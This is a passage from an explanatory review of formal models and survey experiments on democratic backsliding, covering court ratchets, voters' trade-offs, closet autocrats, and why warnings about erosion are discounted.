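Better foresight would have saved the citizens in this example, but it does not save the court modeled in *Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2020). The court can stop the executive alone, so it has no coordination problem.

The executive's authority over some area of policy is a number *y* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). In each round the executive claims a level of authority, and the court either upholds the claim or strikes it down. If the court upholds it, the executive keeps that level for good, and it becomes the fallback position in the next dispute. If the court strikes it down, the executive keeps the previous level but can never expand it again. The executive always wants more. The court's payoff in each round is

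−(*y* − *κ* − *θ*)²,

where *κ* is the level of authority the court thinks right in ordinary times. The term *θ* changes at random from round to round and is high in a war or disaster, when the court wants the executive to be able to do more.

Suppose that *κ* is 0.3, the executive already has authority of 0.4, and times are ordinary, so *θ* is 0. The court's loss is 0.1², or 0.01. Upholding a claim to 0.5 would raise the loss to 0.04, but upholding a claim to 0.41 would raise it only to 0.0121. The executive can make this immediate increase as small as it likes by claiming less. The harm from rejecting a claim does not shrink in the same way, because a rejection would freeze authority at 0.4 even in a future emergency so severe that the court would want the executive to have full power. So there is always some claim small enough for the court to uphold. Once the court upholds 0.41, it cannot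 return to 0.4, and the executive can make another small claim from there.

Howell and colleagues prove that this ratchet eventually gives the executive complete authority in every equilibrium of the basic model. This holds even if severe emergencies are extremely rare, as long as they are possible. In *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue that the court is weak because it knows it might one day agree with the executive.

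To check whether the court gives in only because a rejection is so drastic, Howell and colleagues try a milder rule, under which a rejection merely caps future claims at the level the court has just refused. The court still upholds some expansion in every round, but they can show that the executive ends up with everything only if it is sufficiently patient or sufficiently impatient. They also let two rival politicians compete for office. A politician who expects to lose might welcome limits that would bind a successor, but executive power keeps growing unless incumbents are quite likely to lose.

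The assumption that courts never take back authority is harder to relax. Howell and colleagues acknowledge that real courts sometimes reverse themselves, and that a rule limiting wartime precedents to wartime could change the result. During emergencies, the Roman Republic appointed dictators whose powers lapsed after about six months, so an emergency did not permanently raise the fallback position. This worked for centuries before Sulla and then Julius Caesar abused the office. The model also leaves out legislatures, parties and public opinion. It gives a good reason not to rely on courts alone, but it does not predict that every executive will end up with full power.

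### What happened in sixteen countries

Haggard and Kaufman looked for effects of gradual change in sixteen countries where elected governments had weakened democracy. They compared expert scores for judicial independence, repression of civic groups, media censorship and the autonomy of election authorities. In most of the countries all four got worse. In several, including Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela, the scores took roughly a decade or more to reach their lowest point.

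They propose that incremental abuses help the leader in two ways. The first is institutional, because courts, civil liberties and fair elections protect each other, and weakening one makes the others easier to attack. This lowers the chance of success in the twenty-slice example. The second is psychological, because people judge each change against the current state of affairs, which already includes earlier changes, so abuses come to seem normal. Oppositions become divided and disoriented, and much of the public may not notice that elections have become unfair until it is too late to do much about it.

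Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in 1998, and the new constitution that followed increased his powers. But it also let voters recall the president, and his decree powers were more limited than those of presidents in democratic Argentina and Brazil. Haggard and Kaufman argue that the constitution's autocratic purpose is clear only in retrospect. After the recall vote of 2004 failed, Chávez's majority in congress enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 to 32 members and filled the new seats with loyalists. The opposition's boycott of the 2005 congressional elections gave him complete control of the legislature. The country fell below Haggard and Kaufman's threshold for democracy a year later.

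Venezuelans had not been passive, however. Opponents held huge protests and general strikes, and in 2002 some of them joined senior officers in a coup that briefly removed Chávez. Its civilian leader announced that he would dissolve the legislature and scrap the constitution, and support for the coup collapsed. Chávez could then present himself as democracy's defender and purge the military. Here the early steps did provoke resistance, but it was divided and partly undemocratic. Opponents who see the same danger often disagree about urgency and methods, as Somer and McCoy (2026) observe in *Alarm or Caution?*

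Vladimir Putin's government forced Russia's main independent news channel under the control of a state-owned company in 2000 and 2001, and curbed the power of regional governors. Many Russians saw a president restoring order after the chaos of the 1990s. Specialists were uncertain too, and some Western scholars still described the country as a democracy in 2004. Haggard and Kaufman doubt that anyone could have stopped Putin in those years, because he was popular and the liberal opposition was weak. If they are right, moving in small steps may have done less to prevent resistance within Russia than to leave foreign governments unsure how to respond.

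These cases fit the theory well, but they cannot show how much gradualness matters. Haggard and Kaufman define backsliding as incremental, so their sample has no abrupt cases for comparison. It also leaves out countries where a leader took a few small steps and then stopped or met successful resistance. Haggard and Kaufman themselves call for closer study of the order in which leaders introduce measures and when oppositions might have blocked them.

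### When one step makes the next more likely

Resisting a measure because of what might follow it is a slippery slope argument, which people tend to distrust. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, gives the main objection, which is that anyone who rejected every measure that could be the first step toward something terrible would have to reject nearly all government action. For example, creating a police force could lead to arming it, then to officers shooting innocent people, and eventually to a police state. Some countries have gone that way, yet hardly anyone concludes that there should be no police. Refusing to act can also start a slide. If a government leaves a corrupt court alone for fear of setting a precedent, voters may turn to someone who promises to abolish it.

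Volokh asks how step A would make others more likely to take step B. Sometimes there is no good reason to think it would, since well-informed voters who oppose B today will usually still oppose it after A. But A can also make B easier to carry out or weaken the people who would have blocked it. In Volokh's example, the police could use a gun register to find out whose homes to search if the government later banned guns. A burdensome register might also reduce the number of gun owners, and so the number of voters opposed to a ban.

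The case for resisting a small step is strongest when the step weakens whoever could stop the next one. For example, a change to judges' retirement age that applies only to future appointees does little to help the government pass its next law. But if the change forces out the judges who would review that law and lets the government choose their replacements, opponents have good reason to resist it, even if the new age is sensible. They don't need to know what the leader intends, because the next government could also take advantage of the weakened court.

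A step may also be a sign of what a leader plans, even if it makes nothing else easier. Such a sign is a weaker basis for alarm, because its value depends on how often leaders with no such plans take the same step. If ordinary reformers and aspiring autocrats are equally likely to reorganize a ministry, citizens learn nothing about a leader's plans from a reorganization. In the twenty-slice example, though, citizens don't need much evidence. If a leader who means to continue is 1.4 times as likely to take the first step as one who doesn't, seeing that step would raise citizens' estimate of the probability that the leader means to continue from 0.3 to 0.375, just enough to make resistance worthwhile.

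Mistaken alarm can also do harm. Volokh points out that fear of what others will do next may be enough to make people block a reform that nearly everyone would like. He suggests that firm constitutional rights can therefore make reform easier. Someone who trusts the courts to stop the feared next step can judge the reform on its merits, but someone who has lost that trust may have to oppose both.

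## Why might informed voters keep an incumbent who weakens democracy?

Someone who is afraid to protest can still vote against the government. The ballot is secret, voting takes little effort, and in a race between two candidates voters don't have to guess what others will do. The coordination problem that kept Ada at home should matter much less on election day. Yet Turkish voters gave Erdoğan's party growing shares of the vote while it took control of the courts, and in 2004 Venezuelans voted against recalling Chávez.

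Some of these voters may have been misinformed, or may not have cared much about democracy. But game theorists have found several reasons why voters who understand the situation fairly well and prefer democracy might still keep an incumbent who is weakening it.

### Trading fair elections for policy

The simplest reason is that voters care about things besides democracy. In a model by the political scientist Milan Svolik, which Grillo and colleagues summarize, an incumbent can manipulate an election to win over uninformed voters. Informed voters all dislike manipulation equally but disagree about policy.

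Suppose the incumbent offers a policy at 0.5 on a left-right scale and the challenger offers one at −0.5. A voter's loss from a policy is the square of its distance from the voter's own position, so a voter at position *b* gains 2*b* from the incumbent's policy relative to the challenger's. If the incumbent manipulates the election to a degree of 0.6, each informed voter loses 0.6², or 0.36, by keeping him. A voter at 0.1 gains only 0.2 from the incumbent's policy and so switches to the challenger, while a voter at 0.8 gains 1.6 and stays with the incumbent.

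Only voters between 0 and 0.18 switch away from the incumbent. If the electorate is polarized, few people are in that range, so the incumbent can manipulate the election without losing many votes.

There is good evidence that voters make this trade. Graham and Svolik (2020) found that only a small fraction of Americans put democratic principles first when choosing between candidates, and that strong partisans and people with extreme policy views were less likely to do so. Svolik also studied Istanbul's 2019 mayoral election, which the authorities annulled after Erdoğan's party narrowly lost. The same candidates ran again three months later, and the opposition won by a much larger margin. Changes in turnout seem to have contributed more to the increase than voters switching sides.

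Voters may give up some democracy for a benefit that isn't partisan. In a model by Gratton and Lee, also covered by Grillo and colleagues, everyone wants protection from dangers, such as terrorist attacks, that only an authoritarian leader can handle. Once in office, that leader can censor the news to exaggerate the danger.

Svolik's model explains gradual erosion less well because its voters consider the manipulation of one election but not whether they will be able to remove the incumbent later.

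### Losing the ability to choose

*Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski 2023) is mainly about that later choice. In its model, voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a leader when a better one comes along.

The incumbent can tilt the system in his favor during each term. The probability that he stays in office even if he loses the vote starts at 0. If he leaves the system alone, this probability stays the same. If he tilts it, the probability rises to a random level between its current value and 1.

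Suppose the voters are at position 0 and the incumbent is at 0.4, with losses again equal to squared distance. Voters lose 0.16 per term under the incumbent. Some challengers share the voters' views and would cause them no loss. The others are extremists at −1, who would cause them a loss of 1 per term.

| Election | Challenger | Chance that the incumbent survives a lost vote | What voters do |
|---|---|---|---|
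| 1 | Extremist | 0.20 | Keep the incumbent |
| 2 | Extremist | 0.45 | Keep the incumbent |
| 3 | Extremist | 0.70 | Keep the incumbent |
| 4 | Shares voters' views | 0.85 | Vote against him, but he probably stays |

Voters have good reason to keep the incumbent in the first three elections, even though they can see exactly what he is doing to the electoral system. Even if they could never remove him, four terms would bring them a total loss of 0.64, which is less than the loss from a single term under the extremist. But when a better candidate appears, they have only a 15 percent chance of getting that candidate into office.

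A very unpopular incumbent can also erode democracy, for a different reason. Suppose he stands at 0.9, so voters lose 0.81 in each term he serves, and nine challengers in ten share the voters' views. Two terms remain, and the first challenger is an extremist who would not tilt the system. If voters trusted the incumbent not to tilt it either, they would keep him. They would lose 0.81 now and another 0.08 on average in the next term, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the next challenger is an extremist too. Their expected loss would total 0.89, compared with 1.10 if they chose the extremist now.

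But suppose voters expect the incumbent to give himself a 50% chance of staying in office even if he loses the next vote. This adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.81, or 0.365, to voters' loss from keeping him. The total is now 1.26, so they vote for the extremist. The incumbent would like to promise a fair election, but voters have no reason to believe him, since he would probably lose it. He therefore gains little from restraint, and his best hope of staying in power is to tilt the system in his favor.

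In a working-paper version, Luo and Przeworski call these two routes "populism" and "polarization." Democracy is safe from both only when opposing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to citizens. An incumbent then has support to lose, and voters are willing to withdraw it if he tilts the system. They add that citizens must let the more appealing incumbents gain some security in office. Punishing every small advantage can backfire, because a leader who expects to lose whatever he does has no reason to hold back.

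Some indirect evidence supports the idea that voters value democracy for the choice it gives them. In an experiment by Frederiksen on British politics, adding a third party led some voters who abandoned a manipulative incumbent to choose it over the main opposition, but it did not increase the total number who abandoned him. Grillo and colleagues think this fits the model, because an extra rival makes a good replacement more likely and manipulation therefore less harmful. Other explanations would also fit the result.

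The model probably understates what voters lose because it assumes the incumbent's position never changes, so the voters in the table are stuck with someone they find tolerable. Real leaders may become more corrupt or extreme once they no longer fear elections, and a voter who expected this would want to act earlier. The model also treats the electorate as one person, so opponents never have trouble agreeing on a challenger.

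### Reformer or closet autocrat

The voters in these models know what the incumbent wants. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025) consider voters who don't know whether the incumbent is an ideologue, who wants only large policy changes, or a closet autocrat, who also wants power for its own sake. Both types need a reform that loosens the limits on what the government can do.

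The Stanford Daily's *‘Voters would not knowingly support an autocrat,’ professor says* (2021) reports an example Nalepa gave in a talk. In 2018 Poland imposed a retirement age of 65 on judges. The reform removed holdovers from the communist era and made the courts more efficient, but also let the government fill the Supreme Court with its supporters. Nalepa argued that either type of leader could have introduced it.

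A simplified version of the model shows how large a reform voters will accept. Let *r* be its size, from 0 to 1. Both types of leader want as much policy change as possible, so policy moves from 0 to *r*. Voters want it to move to *β*, which measures their taste for change, and they lose (*r* − *β*)² if it ends up elsewhere. With probability *α* the incumbent is a closet autocrat, who will abuse the new powers and cost voters a further *r*². If they replace him, policy stays at 0 and they lose *β*². They therefore keep him if

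(*r* − *β*)² + *αr*² ≤ *β*².

Expanding the square and dividing by *r* gives

*r* ≤ 2*β* / (1 + *α*).

If *β* is 0.4, voters accept a reform of up to 0.73 when the chance of an autocrat is 0.1, and up to 0.53 when it is 0.5. The limit rises with their taste for change. (Grillo and colleagues write at one point that it falls, but their own interpretation of the result agrees with this derivation.)

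Both types of incumbent can gain the most by proposing the largest reform voters will accept, so voters can't tell from the proposal which type they have. With *α* at 0.1, that reform is 0.73. If the leader is an ideologue, voters lose 0.11 by accepting it, which is better than the 0.16 they would lose by replacing him. If he is an autocrat, they lose 0.64 and will regret keeping him, even though it was a reasonable bet.

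Strong democratic convictions do not help much if voters barely suspect the incumbent. If voters mind an autocrat's abuses three times as much, the limit becomes 2*β* / (1 + 3*α*). It falls from 0.73 to 0.62 when *α* is 0.1, but only from 0.79 to 0.78 when *α* is 0.01. Grillo and colleagues conclude that, all else equal, established democracies may be more vulnerable because people there doubt that they could lose their democracy.

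Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland clearly supports the model. *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability* (Chiopris and Nalepa, 2024) describes an experiment around the country's 2019 elections. When people were unsure of an incumbent's intentions, those with less exposure to democratic rule were more likely to reelect an incumbent who was making sweeping changes. This fits the formula if exposure to democracy makes people mind abuses more.

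Suspicion also depends on party. *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power* (2026) reports another Polish experiment, in which supporters of both the governing parties and the opposition saw benign intentions behind reforms of checks and balances when their own party proposed them, and malicious ones when a rival party did. If the government's supporters put *α* at 0.1 and its opponents put it at 0.5, a reform of 0.6 is acceptable only to the supporters, even if both groups want the same amount of change and care equally about democracy.

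The model relies on ideologues having no good way to prove their sincerity. In practice, a government that only wanted more efficient courts could let an independent body choose the new judges. A closet autocrat would be reluctant to do this because he wants control over appointments. Voters could learn something from whether a government accepts such safeguards, though they may find it hard to judge whether the body is really independent.

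In the full model, voters can sometimes set a limit that separates ideologues from autocrats. But this limit rules out the policy they would most like, so they have to give up that policy to be safe from a reform they fear.

### Threatening and then backing down

Uncertainty about how far a leader will go can also affect how people feel about what he does. Grillo and Prato (2021), in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, assume that citizens judge a leader partly by comparing the outcome with what they expected. The leader first decides whether to challenge a democratic norm, and citizens then form an expectation about how far he will go. If he partly backs down, they are relieved, which increases their support for him.

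The table applies their formula to a citizen who mildly favors the leader's policies but opposes backsliding, with payoffs multiplied by 100. After a challenge, she thinks the leader is equally likely to back down or escalate, so her expected payoff is −28, the average of 4 and −60. She weighs the difference between the outcome and this expectation 0.8 times as much as the outcome itself.

| What the leader does | Outcome for the citizen | Difference from expectation | Overall judgment |
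|---|---|---|---|
| Respects the norm | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Challenges it, then backs down | 4 | +32 | 29.6 |
| Challenges it, then escalates | −60 | −32 | −85.6 |

The challenge leaves the citizen worse off even if the leader backs down, but if he does, she likes him more than if he had never made it. Relief must matter enough to her, because the leader would lose support if it counted less than half as much as the outcome. She must also fear that he will go further. If everyone knew he was bluffing, citizens would expect 4 and feel no relief when they got it.

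Grillo and Prato call leaders who exploit this effect opportunistic authoritarians. Some would respect democratic norms if they didn't want the extra support. The tactic suits leaders whose aims are hard to read, such as those who rely on personal appeal and often depart from their party's traditional platform. Strong parties and independent media make it less useful by giving citizens a better idea of what to expect from a leader.

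A stronger attachment to democracy can make it more attractive for a leader to attack democracy and then back down, because voters who fear an attack more are also more relieved when it stops. Stronger courts and legislatures can also encourage more leaders to try an attack, because they reduce the damage from one that is abandoned, although fewer leaders go on to escalate.

Boris Johnson's suspension of the British Parliament in August 2019 is one of Grillo and Prato's main examples. 30 percent of the public supported the suspension and 46 percent opposed it. Johnson's net approval (the share who approved minus the share who disapproved) fell from −7 in late July to −18 in mid-September. The Supreme Court then ruled the suspension unlawful, and Johnson accepted the ruling. By the end of October his net approval was +2, and he won an election in December. In Turkey, Erdoğan accepted his party's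 second defeat in Istanbul, and his net approval rose from −6.6 in April to +1.3 in September.

These cases are suggestive, but other events could explain the recoveries. Johnson also reached a Brexit deal with the European Union in October, which his supporters badly wanted. Erdoğan's approval had fallen to its April level before the electoral council annulled the first vote in May, although his party was by then demanding the annulment. In Poland, Law and Justice dropped its support for a near-total abortion ban after mass protests in 2016. The party's own support had fallen from about 40 to 35 percent and returned only to 38, so backing down may have limited the damage without producing a gain.

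Grillo and Prato compare their theory with two simpler ones. The first is that people become desensitized to violations, but then a leader would have no reason to retreat. The second is that leaders challenge norms to find out how much opposition there is. That would explain retreats, but a leader who retreated because opposition was strong should end up much less popular, and Johnson did not.

### What voters do after a violation

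Jacob (2024), in *Citizens as a democratic safeguard*, tested whether voters withdraw support once they know about a violation. His survey experiment in Poland followed the order of real elections. Participants first chose between a candidate from Law and Justice, the governing party, and one from the liberal Civic Coalition, then learned whether their candidate had won. Some of those whose candidate won were told that he had refused to appoint members of another party to the electoral commission. Those whose candidate lost were told whether he had accepted defeat. Participants then rated this behavior and said whether they would vote for the same politician next time.

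Jacob found that voters generally disapproved when their own candidate broke the rules, but this had little or no effect on how they planned to vote. Better-informed and more liberal voters were more critical, but Jacob found no group that changed its vote because it disapproved.

Ignorance can't easily explain this result, since participants knew what their candidate had done and recognized it as wrong. The result partly fits the idea that voters trade democracy for other things, but in Svolik's model moderates should switch, and Jacob's moderates did not. Perhaps even they thought voting for the other party would be worse. Participants may also have disapproved of one act without concluding that their candidate was an aspiring autocrat, as Chiopris and colleagues would expect.

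Jacob's "sequence" is the order of vote, violation and next vote. He did not vary the order in which a leader commits several violations. *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung 2025) did vary that order. In January 2024, 4,234 Americans read about a hypothetical governor who shared their policy views and, for partisans, their party. The governor took six actions, three months apart. After each one, participants said whether they would vote to recall the governor.

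In one version, the governor's violations escalated from the mildest, barring election officials from accepting money from nonpartisan charities, to the worst, proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission. Another version reversed the order, and a third mixed the order. A comparison group read about six controversial actions that did not violate democratic principles.

| Order of the governor's actions | Increase in the likelihood of recall in any given period, relative to the comparison group |
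|---|---|
| Mildest first | 37% |
| Mixed | 43% |
| Worst first | 81% |

After the governor's first action, 30 percent of participants wanted to recall him if it was the mildest violation, and 52 percent did if it was the worst. By the end, the order no longer mattered. In each of the three versions with violations, 18 to 19 percent of participants had never chosen recall, compared with 40 percent in the comparison group. Starting with the mildest violation gave the governor more time, which in a real country he could use to weaken the courts or the press. In the experiment, his early actions did not make a later recall harder.

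A governor who starts with the mildest violation resembles a closet autocrat who wants to look like a reformer. Starting with the worst violation resembles the lowering of expectations in Grillo and Prato's model, and it worked badly. But this is not a strict test of their theory, because Yeung's governor goes on to commit other violations instead of backing down, which gives voters little reason to feel relieved.

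Yeung's participants seem much more willing than Jacob's to punish a politician from their own party, most likely because they could remove the governor without voting for a rival. Jacob's participants had to consider an opponent from the other main party. A recall vote is also easy to cast in a survey, and even in the comparison group, 60 percent of participants chose it at least once. Yeung's results are therefore better evidence about the order of violations than about how many Americans would remove a real governor.

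### Where the models conflict

| Model | Why voters keep the incumbent | Effect of polarization | Effect of caring more about democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svolik | They like his policies more than they dislike manipulation | More manipulation | Less manipulation |
| Luo and Przeworski | The available challenger seems worse | Erosion if voters oppose him regardless of the challenger | Not in the model |
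| Chiopris and colleagues | He may be a sincere reformer | Can lead to more erosion | Little protection if voters suspect little |
| Grillo and Prato | They are relieved that he backed down | Fewer mild challenges, more severe ones | Can lead to more challenges |

The disagreement over polarization is partly about what leaders want. In Svolik's model, polarized voters forgive more, so a leader loses less support through manipulation. For Grillo and Prato, these voters also give a leader less credit for backing down, so threatening democratic norms becomes a less useful way to gain support. Only leaders who actually want to escalate still have reason to challenge those norms. Among sixteen mostly European democracies, the more polarized ones had fewer small declines in their V-Dem scores and more large ones, which fits this argument. Grillo and Prato treat this as a preliminary check, and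 with sixteen countries it is weak evidence.

Some voters think winning an election entitles a leader to do as he likes, but none of the four models includes such voters. In survey experiments by Grossman and colleagues, which Grillo and colleagues discuss, Americans evaluated a governor who had improperly appointed a judge to a state supreme court. Some did not object even when he came from the opposing party, as long as a majority had elected him. These people valued democracy but took it to mean majority rule, so telling them democracy was in danger might not have changed their minds.

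The models also imply conflicting strategies for the opposition. If voters cannot tell a reformer from an autocrat, the opposition should look for evidence of the leader's intentions. Such evidence would do little to sway voters who already know his intentions and prefer his policies. A more moderate challenger might win over more of them. But in Luo and Przeworski's model, a challenger who is too attractive can leave the incumbent unable to win fairly, which gives him a strong reason to tilt the election.

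## Why are warnings about erosion so often disbelieved?

Voters who suspect that a reformer is a closet autocrat, as in the model by Chiopris and colleagues, need evidence, but few can gather it themselves. Hardly anyone outside the government sees a minister pressure a prosecutor or reads a draft broadcasting law. People learn of such things from journalists, judges, auditors and opposition politicians, who usually know more than the public but may have motives of their own. An opposition leader may want the prime minister's job, and a judge who objects to a court reform may fear losing their post.

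A voter who hears a warning has to judge both the politician it is about and the people giving it. Hugo Chávez's opponents in Venezuela were right that he was a danger to democracy, but they gave voters a reason to doubt it when it came out that one of their advertisements contained faked audio of violent speech.

### An opposition that gains from false alarms

The political scientist Michael Miller studied this problem in a 2021 model that Grillo and colleagues summarize. The incumbent decides whether to subvert democracy, and citizens cannot see what he does. An opposition party gets an imperfect signal of his choice and can call on citizens to mobilize. If they overthrow the incumbent, the opposition takes office, so it may be tempted to raise a false alarm.

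An opposition gains more from a false alarm when it is unlikely to win the next election. Suppose, hypothetically, that a false alarm has a 30 percent chance of bringing down the government before the election. Raising one would increase the chance of taking office from 50 to 65 percent for an opposition with an even chance of winning the election, a gain of 15 percentage points. For an opposition with only a 10 percent chance of winning, it would increase that chance to 37 percent, a gain of 27 points. If a false alarm also harms the opposition as much as a 20-point drop in its chance of taking office would, only the weaker opposition will raise one.

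If citizens become readier to defend democracy, so that a false alarm works half the time, the stronger opposition too has reason to raise one, because doing so can lift its chance of taking power from 50 to 75 percent. The incumbent also has less to lose by actually seizing power, since his opponents may well overthrow him on a false charge. Miller finds that democracy is stable only if elections are competitive and the public is not too ready to mobilize.

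Citizens in the model know that the opposition might be lying. They mobilize more readily if they trust the opposition to raise the alarm only when it has evidence, if they think the evidence is accurate, and if they don't share the incumbent's politics. The paradox therefore applies to a public that responds strongly to alarms even though some are false. It is not a reason to prefer apathetic citizens, who would not respond to true alarms either.

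### An outlet that may be malicious

News media can have hidden motives even if they have no hope of taking office. In *Propaganda, Alternative Media, and Accountability in Fragile Democracies*, Li, Raiha and Shotts consider a country where an aspiring autocrat would control the mainstream media and use them to praise his policies. Voters can also turn to an independent outlet, but they don't know whether it is truthful or malicious. A truthful outlet accuses only aspiring autocrats of subversion, while a malicious one accuses every incumbent. They cite Peru's Canal N, which helped bring down President Alberto Fujimori, as a truthful outlet, and the American broadcaster Alex Jones, who called Barack Obama a "would-be dictator," as a malicious one.

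Voters heed a media outlet's warnings about erosion if the outlet is probably truthful and ignore them if it is probably malicious. If they ignore them, aspiring autocrats can win reelection through propaganda. When the outlet's honesty is less certain, voters may heed its warnings but get worse government as a result. Suppose that hard work raises an honest leader's chance of reelection from 50 to 90 percent, and that the leader will work hard only for a gain of at least 30 points. If there is a 40 percent chance that the outlet is malicious, and voters always believe it, hard work helps the leader only in the other 60 percent of cases. The gain falls to 24 points, so the leader stops working hard.

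In this model, the truthful outlet always knows what the leader has done, whereas real journalists and investigators are often unsure and have to decide how much evidence they need before accusing anyone.

### When caution makes warnings less believable

Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo, political scientists at the University of Chicago, model that decision. According to Steimer's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* (2026), they wanted to know why warnings often have no effect, as when persistent fact-checking failed to deter Donald Trump from making false statements.

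Their model has an incumbent, a voter and an oversight body, such as a newspaper or an anticorruption commission. The incumbent can act cleanly, which takes slightly more effort but raises no suspicion, or do something harmless that looks suspicious. Occasionally he also gets a chance to subvert democracy. In Steimer's article, Luo's example of a gray-area act is Trump's wish to add himself to Mount Rushmore, which doesn't necessarily harm citizens but might look like a power grab.

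The oversight body detects a suspicious act with probability *q* and then investigates whether it was subversive. An honest body criticizes the incumbent only if the evidence is strong enough, while a malicious one criticizes every suspicious act it detects but cannot invent one. The voter sees only whether the body criticizes the incumbent. She prefers his policies to the challenger's, but would remove him if she thought it likely enough that he had subverted democracy.

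This game can have two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the incumbent loses office if he is criticized at all. Harmless but suspicious acts are not worth that risk, so he avoids them. Any suspicious act that the body detects must therefore be subversive. Honest and malicious bodies both criticize it, so the voter can believe the criticism without knowing which kind of body it comes from.

The incumbent may still attempt subversion in the hope of escaping detection. If office is worth 1 to him, subversion adds *b*, and the chance of detection is *q*, an attempt gives him (1 − *q*)(1 + *b*) on average, while acting cleanly gives him 1. With *b* at 0.5, he makes the attempt if the chance of detection is below one in three.

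In the other equilibrium, the voter ignores all criticism. The incumbent then has no reason to avoid suspicious acts, and he subverts democracy whenever he can. Since most suspicious acts are harmless, an honest body must be selective to avoid false alarms. But when honest bodies issue fewer warnings, a larger share of all warnings comes from malicious bodies. Gulotty and Luo call this the fake news effect.

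Suppose oversight bodies detect 1,000 suspicious acts, 100 of them subversive, and malicious bodies handle a tenth of the cases. The table gives hypothetical counts of warnings, with the number of correct warnings in parentheses.

| What honest bodies do | Honest warnings | Malicious warnings | Share of all warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticize every suspicious act | 900 (90) | 100 (10) | 10% |
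| Require good evidence | 61 (45) | 100 (10) | 34% |
| Require near-certainty | 9 (9) | 100 (10) | 17% |

When honest bodies require near-certainty instead of good evidence before issuing a warning, the share of their warnings that are correct rises from 74 to 100 percent. But malicious bodies then issue 92 percent of all warnings, up from 62 percent, and the voter can't tell the two kinds of bodies apart. If she would remove the incumbent only when the chance of subversion is at least 30 percent, she heeds warnings when honest bodies require good evidence but ignores them when they require near-certainty. Polarization makes the problem worse, because a voter who strongly prefers the incumbent's policies needs a higher chance of subversion before she will remove him. If she needed 40 percent, warnings wouldn't persuade her under any of the three standards.

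Under the middle standard, a voter who needs 30 percent would gain by heeding criticism, so ignoring all of it cannot be an equilibrium. The equilibrium in which criticism leads to removal is possible under any standard, because a leader who expects to lose office over any criticism avoids harmless acts that others could mistake for subversion. So the same voter and oversight body can end up with either outcome, depending on what they and the leader expect.

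Gulotty and Luo use Watergate to illustrate effective oversight. Richard Nixon's allies tried to discredit the press and the congressional investigators, but in a July 1973 poll only 17 percent of Americans agreed that the press was just out to get him. Gulotty and Luo contrast this with the case of Thaksin Shinawatra, who won Thailand's 2001 election after an anticorruption commission had accused him of failing to report assets. He called the omission an honest mistake, his lawyers accused the commission of bias, and the Constitutional Court acquitted him by 8 votes to 7. The Thai case fits the model only loosely, because judges made the decision and voters influenced it at most indirectly.

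The model relies heavily on the assumption that critics cannot invent an offense, but Chávez's opponents did fake evidence. If critics can accuse a blameless leader as easily as a guilty one, behaving well offers a leader less protection. The model also has only one oversight body, whereas real voters can compare several and may know which have been right before.

### Do leaders' excuses persuade people?

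A leader accused of subverting democracy often claims to be defending it. *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* (Bor and Mazepus, 2026) tested whether this works with 3,008 participants in the United States and 2,000 in Poland. The Americans read a mock news article about a state law that let an official appoint special election commissioners and order new elections. The Poles read about a plan to increase political control over public television.

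In each country, the researchers varied which party was behind the measure and how the party justified it. Some participants read no justification. Others read the party's claim that it had a mandate from the majority, or that a rival party threatened democracy. Every version included criticism from opponents and a nonpartisan organization. The table shows how each feature changed average support on a scale from 0 to 1.

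| Feature of the article | United States | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own party was behind the measure | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Party claimed a majority mandate | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Party claimed that a rival threatened democracy | +0.01 | +0.04 |

Partisanship mattered far more than the excuses. Only one excuse, the claim about a rival in Poland, had a statistically clear effect. One reason the excuses had so little effect is that many people barely noticed them. Only 59 percent of the Americans could identify the excuse afterward. In Poland, Bor and Mazepus made participants reread the article if they answered questions about it incorrectly, but the excuses still affected only supporters of the party making them, by 0.06 to 0.08. Earlier experiments in Britain and Spain had found more support for such measures when leaders appealed to the majority, so the evidence on appeals to the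 majority is mixed.

These results suggest that leaders can't easily talk people into accepting subversion, but they are not a good test of Gulotty and Luo's model. Neither excuse included a claim that the nonpartisan critics were acting in bad faith, which is what Thaksin's lawyers said of the commission. The experiment also can't show how much difference the criticism made, because everyone read it.

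### Do warnings persuade people?

*Beautiful Spark of Democracy* (van Lit, 2025) reports an experiment with 9,158 people in the Netherlands, Germany and France. Participants read that Norway's prime minister had proposed a new organization. Depending on the version, it would have the power to withdraw public broadcasters' licenses or to dismiss Supreme Court judges. The prime minister's justification also varied: he gave no reason, said the plan would fight corruption, or openly said it would increase the government's control. Some participants also read that the Supreme Court strongly opposed the plan. They all then rated from 1 to 7 whether it would make Norway less or more democratic.

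The court's warning lowered the average rating by 0.10, while the anticorruption excuse raised it by 0.19. The warning worked less well when the judges were defending their own jobs. When the prime minister cited corruption, the rating was 2.13 without a warning, 1.90 when the court spoke up for broadcasters, and 2.21 when the judges spoke up for themselves. The 2.21 rating is not clearly different from the rating without a warning.

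The anticorruption excuse had an effect of 0.19 on a seven-point scale, equivalent to about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is similar to the effects of the excuses in Bor and Mazepus's study, although one study measured support and the other measured how democratic people thought a plan was. Ratings in van Lit's experiment were already so low that a warning could not lower them much further. Most participants recognized the danger without a warning, perhaps because the plan was in a foreign country and they had no party to defend.

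The experiment supports the assumption that people consider a critic's motives. It doesn't test the fake news effect, which would require varying how often honest critics speak up. It also gives little sign that the public is easily mobilized, the condition that tempts Miller's opposition to raise false alarms. Participants who read the court's warning were no more willing to sign a petition, join a protest or take other political action, although people imagining life in Norway may behave differently from people whose own democracy is under threat.

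In a second experiment, 4,785 Dutch participants read about an Argentine member of parliament who opposed limits on demonstrations and said he was worried about democracy. Van Lit varied whether the politician belonged to a governing or an opposition party, and whether he had supported or opposed similar limits before. The table shows how credible participants found him, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Politician's party | Had opposed similar limits before | Had supported similar limits before |
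|---|---|---|
| Opposition | 4.98 | 3.27 |
| Governing | 4.84 | 3.66 |

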